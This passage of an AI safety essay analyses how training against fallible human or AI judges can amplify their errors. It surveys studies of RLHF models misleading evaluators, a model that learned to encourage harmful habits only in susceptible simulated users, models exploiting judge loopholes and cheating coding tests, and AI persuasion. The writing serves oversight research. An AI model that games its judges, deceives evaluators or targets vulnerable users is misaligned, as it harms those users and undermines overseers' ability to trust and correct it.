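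The bound describes the worst case. If training favours clauses that raters judge accurately, the error rate falls. Overseers can look for changes by comparing the model's drafts with ordinary contracts, but this gives only a lower limit on B. For example, double exceptions as a whole may have become six times as common while one rare type became 50 times as common, and nobody will notice unless they count that type separately.

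The number of test questions needed to certify a low enough δ grows in proportion to B. Certifying an induced error rate below 5% takes about 1,200 correct answers in a row when B is 20, and about 60,000 when B is 1,000.

### Selection without any training

Choosing among several answers can raise the error rate, even if nobody trains the model on the judge's verdicts. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are wrong in a way that makes the judge score them above all others. If the model writes ten answers and the judge picks the one with the highest score, that answer will be wrong whenever at least one of the ten is of this kind. The probability of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. It rises to about 63% with 100 answers and about 95% with 300.

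The bound predicts the size of this effect quite well at first. An answer that appears with probability p in one attempt appears among n attempts with probability at most np. Picking the best of n therefore can't make any answer more than n times as frequent, so B is at most n. For ten attempts, the bound is 10% and the exact figure is 9.6%.

The effect depends on the judge overrating the wrong answers. If the wrong answers scored the same as good ones and the judge broke ties at random, the error rate would stay at 1%. If the judge underrated a few good answers, it would usually pick another good one from the ten.

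*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of selection for a judge with a known average error on the model's ordinary answers. It proves that picking the highest-scoring of n answers can make the results worse once n is large enough. In an experiment with school maths problems, accuracy rose at first, then fell as n grew, even though the judge's scores kept rising. The paper's alternative method limits how far the chosen answers can depart from the model's ordinary ones, and its results don't get worse as n grows.

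The drawback of this protection is that the judge's rare errors matter more when the overseer hopes to find better answers. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the judge is completely wrong about 1% of the model's ordinary answers. If the answers worth finding make up a sixteenth of the ordinary ones, Huang and colleagues' theorem shows that every selection method has some case in which its choice scores, on average, at least 0.1 below them. If they make up only a hundredth, the shortfall is at least 0.25.

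### Early evidence from training on human feedback

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes people worse at judging its work. RLHF usually trains a model on the scores of a reward model. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked 35 freelancers to judge the answers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and didn't know whether the model had produced the work before or after training.

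| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, reward model built for this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Answers, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. Each question about a passage had two possible answers, and once the models were trained, the freelancers who judged answers from the first setting did worse than chance. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

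Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll challenged these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the reward model never received the passage, and that the model in training received too little of it to determine the right answer to about 87% of questions. Training could therefore reward an argument for being convincing but not for being correct.

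They repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose. When they removed most of the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but it still didn't fall as the reward rose. So the missing text alone doesn't explain the original result.

A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that withholding the passage imitates judges who have no time to read it. Some human judges are like that, but this doesn't explain why the model being trained should lack the passage too.

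The critics didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, and they would be somewhat surprised if similar cuts explained most of the programming result. They also don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that people can become much worse judges of a model's work when training rewards what looks right and gives the model little chance to be right. The model exploited weaknesses that evaluators shared, but it didn't target particular evaluators, because it had no information about who would judge its work.

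### A model that singled out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence of targeting in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other models. In one set of conversations, users asked for advice about harmful habits. Most preferred responsible advice, but some gave better ratings when the model encouraged the habit.

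Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background information, including when that information didn't describe them as gullible. It gave them harmful encouragement and behaved normally with everyone else. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model, because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

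An overseer who checked 100 random conversations would expect only two with susceptible users and have about a 13% chance of seeing none. The model didn't need to change which users it met, since it could wait for susceptible ones to appear. If the bound on B is based only on how often each kind of user appears, it can't reveal this behaviour. To cover it, the bound has to apply to the user and the model's reply together as one question.

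Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its work. It can exploit only errors that raise its ratings on average across the whole group. This protects against errors peculiar to one rater, but the model can still exploit errors that many raters share.

### Which errors training finds first

More recent experiments show how a model learns through training to exploit a judge's errors without planning to. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems, with other language models as judges. They first taught it to produce 14 kinds of worthless answers occasionally, some of which the judges often accepted. Before starting the training with judges, they multiplied how often the model produced each kind by how often the judge accepted it.

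For example, suppose the model produces one kind of worthless answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts it half the time, while it produces another kind 1% of the time and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. Accepted answers of the first kind then make up 2% of all answers, and those of the second kind 0.9%. At 256 answers per training step, the first kind earns about five rewards and the second about two. Training will probably exploit the first kind first, even though the judge is worse at recognising the second.

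Training exploited a worthless answer in 12 of the 36 main runs. The product correctly predicted which kind of worthless answer came first in all 12, while the judge's rate of wrong acceptance alone did so in only six. Later in training, a kind that the judge accepted more often sometimes replaced the first, so the judge's worst error may matter more the longer training goes on.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the model initially solved about 17% of the time, and never on easy ones, which it solved about 76% of the time. On hard problems, a wrongly accepted answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so it had about 2.6 times as much influence on training. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites an extreme case: on coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Models have the most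 to gain from a judge's errors on difficult work, which is also where oversight matters most.

In the experiment, trial and error also rarely found the judge's errors without the extra teaching. Only 19 of 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 kinds, and no exploitation followed within 300 steps. A more capable model might find such an error by reasoning about the judge, but the experiment didn't test that.

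Other models have found errors without this kind of help. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which five of ten training runs against an AI judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

Judges can make more errors even when models haven't been trained against them. One checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from stronger ones, perhaps because the stronger models' mistakes were harder to spot. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases on one test of tool use, compared with 13.9% for a version with more reinforcement learning. This suggests that the extra training encouraged exploitation, but the comparison covers one model family and uses automatic tests, not human judges.

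### Persuading people directly

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models moved people's views on British policy questions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised them by about 7 pence.

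Listeners could hardly tell when a persuader was inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had lied. The AI's advantage seemed to come from the amount of information it supplied. When it had to match a person's message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

Most of the effect on people's views had disappeared when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later. This does little to protect oversight, because a judge's verdict can enter training within minutes.

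These results show that models can be very persuasive when asked to be. They don't show that training on approval produces this behaviour, and the listeners weren't trying to answer a factual question correctly. The experiments with human judges therefore show exploitation or persuasive ability, but not a model steering people toward questions it knows they misjudge, and the evidence for targeting comes from simulated users.

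### Removing one condition at a time

Random checks reduce the model's influence over which questions the raters see. In the drafts where double exceptions make up 60% of clauses, raters misjudge about 120 of every 400 clauses. A model that could choose the clause for review could pick one of those 120 every time, while a random draw picks one 30% of the time. On ordinary contracts, a random draw would pick a misjudged clause only 5% of the time. Drawing clauses at random can't bring the rate back down to 5%, because the model wrote the contract they are drawn from. A random self-reduction would also remove the model's influence over which clauses the contract contains, but nobody knows of one for contracts.

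If the model must commit to its answers before the verifier chooses what to check, it can't adapt those answers to the questions. However, the raters' misunderstandings existed before the model's training began, so it may already have learned what they overlook by the time it commits. Overseers could choose new raters after the model has finished its work, which would help against errors peculiar to the old ones. But if the new raters learned the same wrong rule about double exceptions, what the model learned about the old raters would still apply to them.

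Fresh labels on the model's current output address the gap between the natural and induced distributions. Overseers can use them to update a reward model trained on older contracts and to detect a rise in the raters' error rate. To detect the rise, a panel that recognises flawed double exceptions would need to review only about 50 random clauses, since it would expect to find about 15 misjudgments instead of two or three. Training on the panel's verdicts would then stop rewarding those flaws.

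If the same raters supply the new labels, 30% of them are wrong and training continues in the same direction. Even a better panel can't correct mistakes it shares with the raters. In many fields, later experience exposes such mistakes, but *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that a wrong safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

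Correcting one error can also shift training toward another. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the kind of worthless answer that had been rewarded in an earlier run, exploitation started only 10 or 20 steps later, with a different kind. After Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, an assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to discourage users from booking at all. Overseers therefore have to keep collecting labels, and each round probably leaves errors that are harder to find.

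If a second model is rewarded for exposing flaws that raters overlooked, training no longer rewards the first model for a flawed double exception, provided that the raters recognise the flaw once it is explained. If they still don't, the second model loses even though it is right, and training teaches it not to point out such flaws. Limiting the length of both models' messages might reduce the effect of volume, but it wouldn't by itself favour the truthful side.

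If the opponent can overrule some judgments, as in the previous section, it doesn't need to persuade the raters. With a limit of 5% of the natural distribution, an opponent that knows the error set can reject the judgments on all the questions in it, however often those questions come up in the model's drafts. But the opponent can also use its 5% to reject sound judgments. Double exceptions make up 10% of ordinary clauses, so it can reject the judgments on half of them, which amounts to 30% of the clauses in the model's drafts. An honest defender would then need an argument that holds without those clauses.
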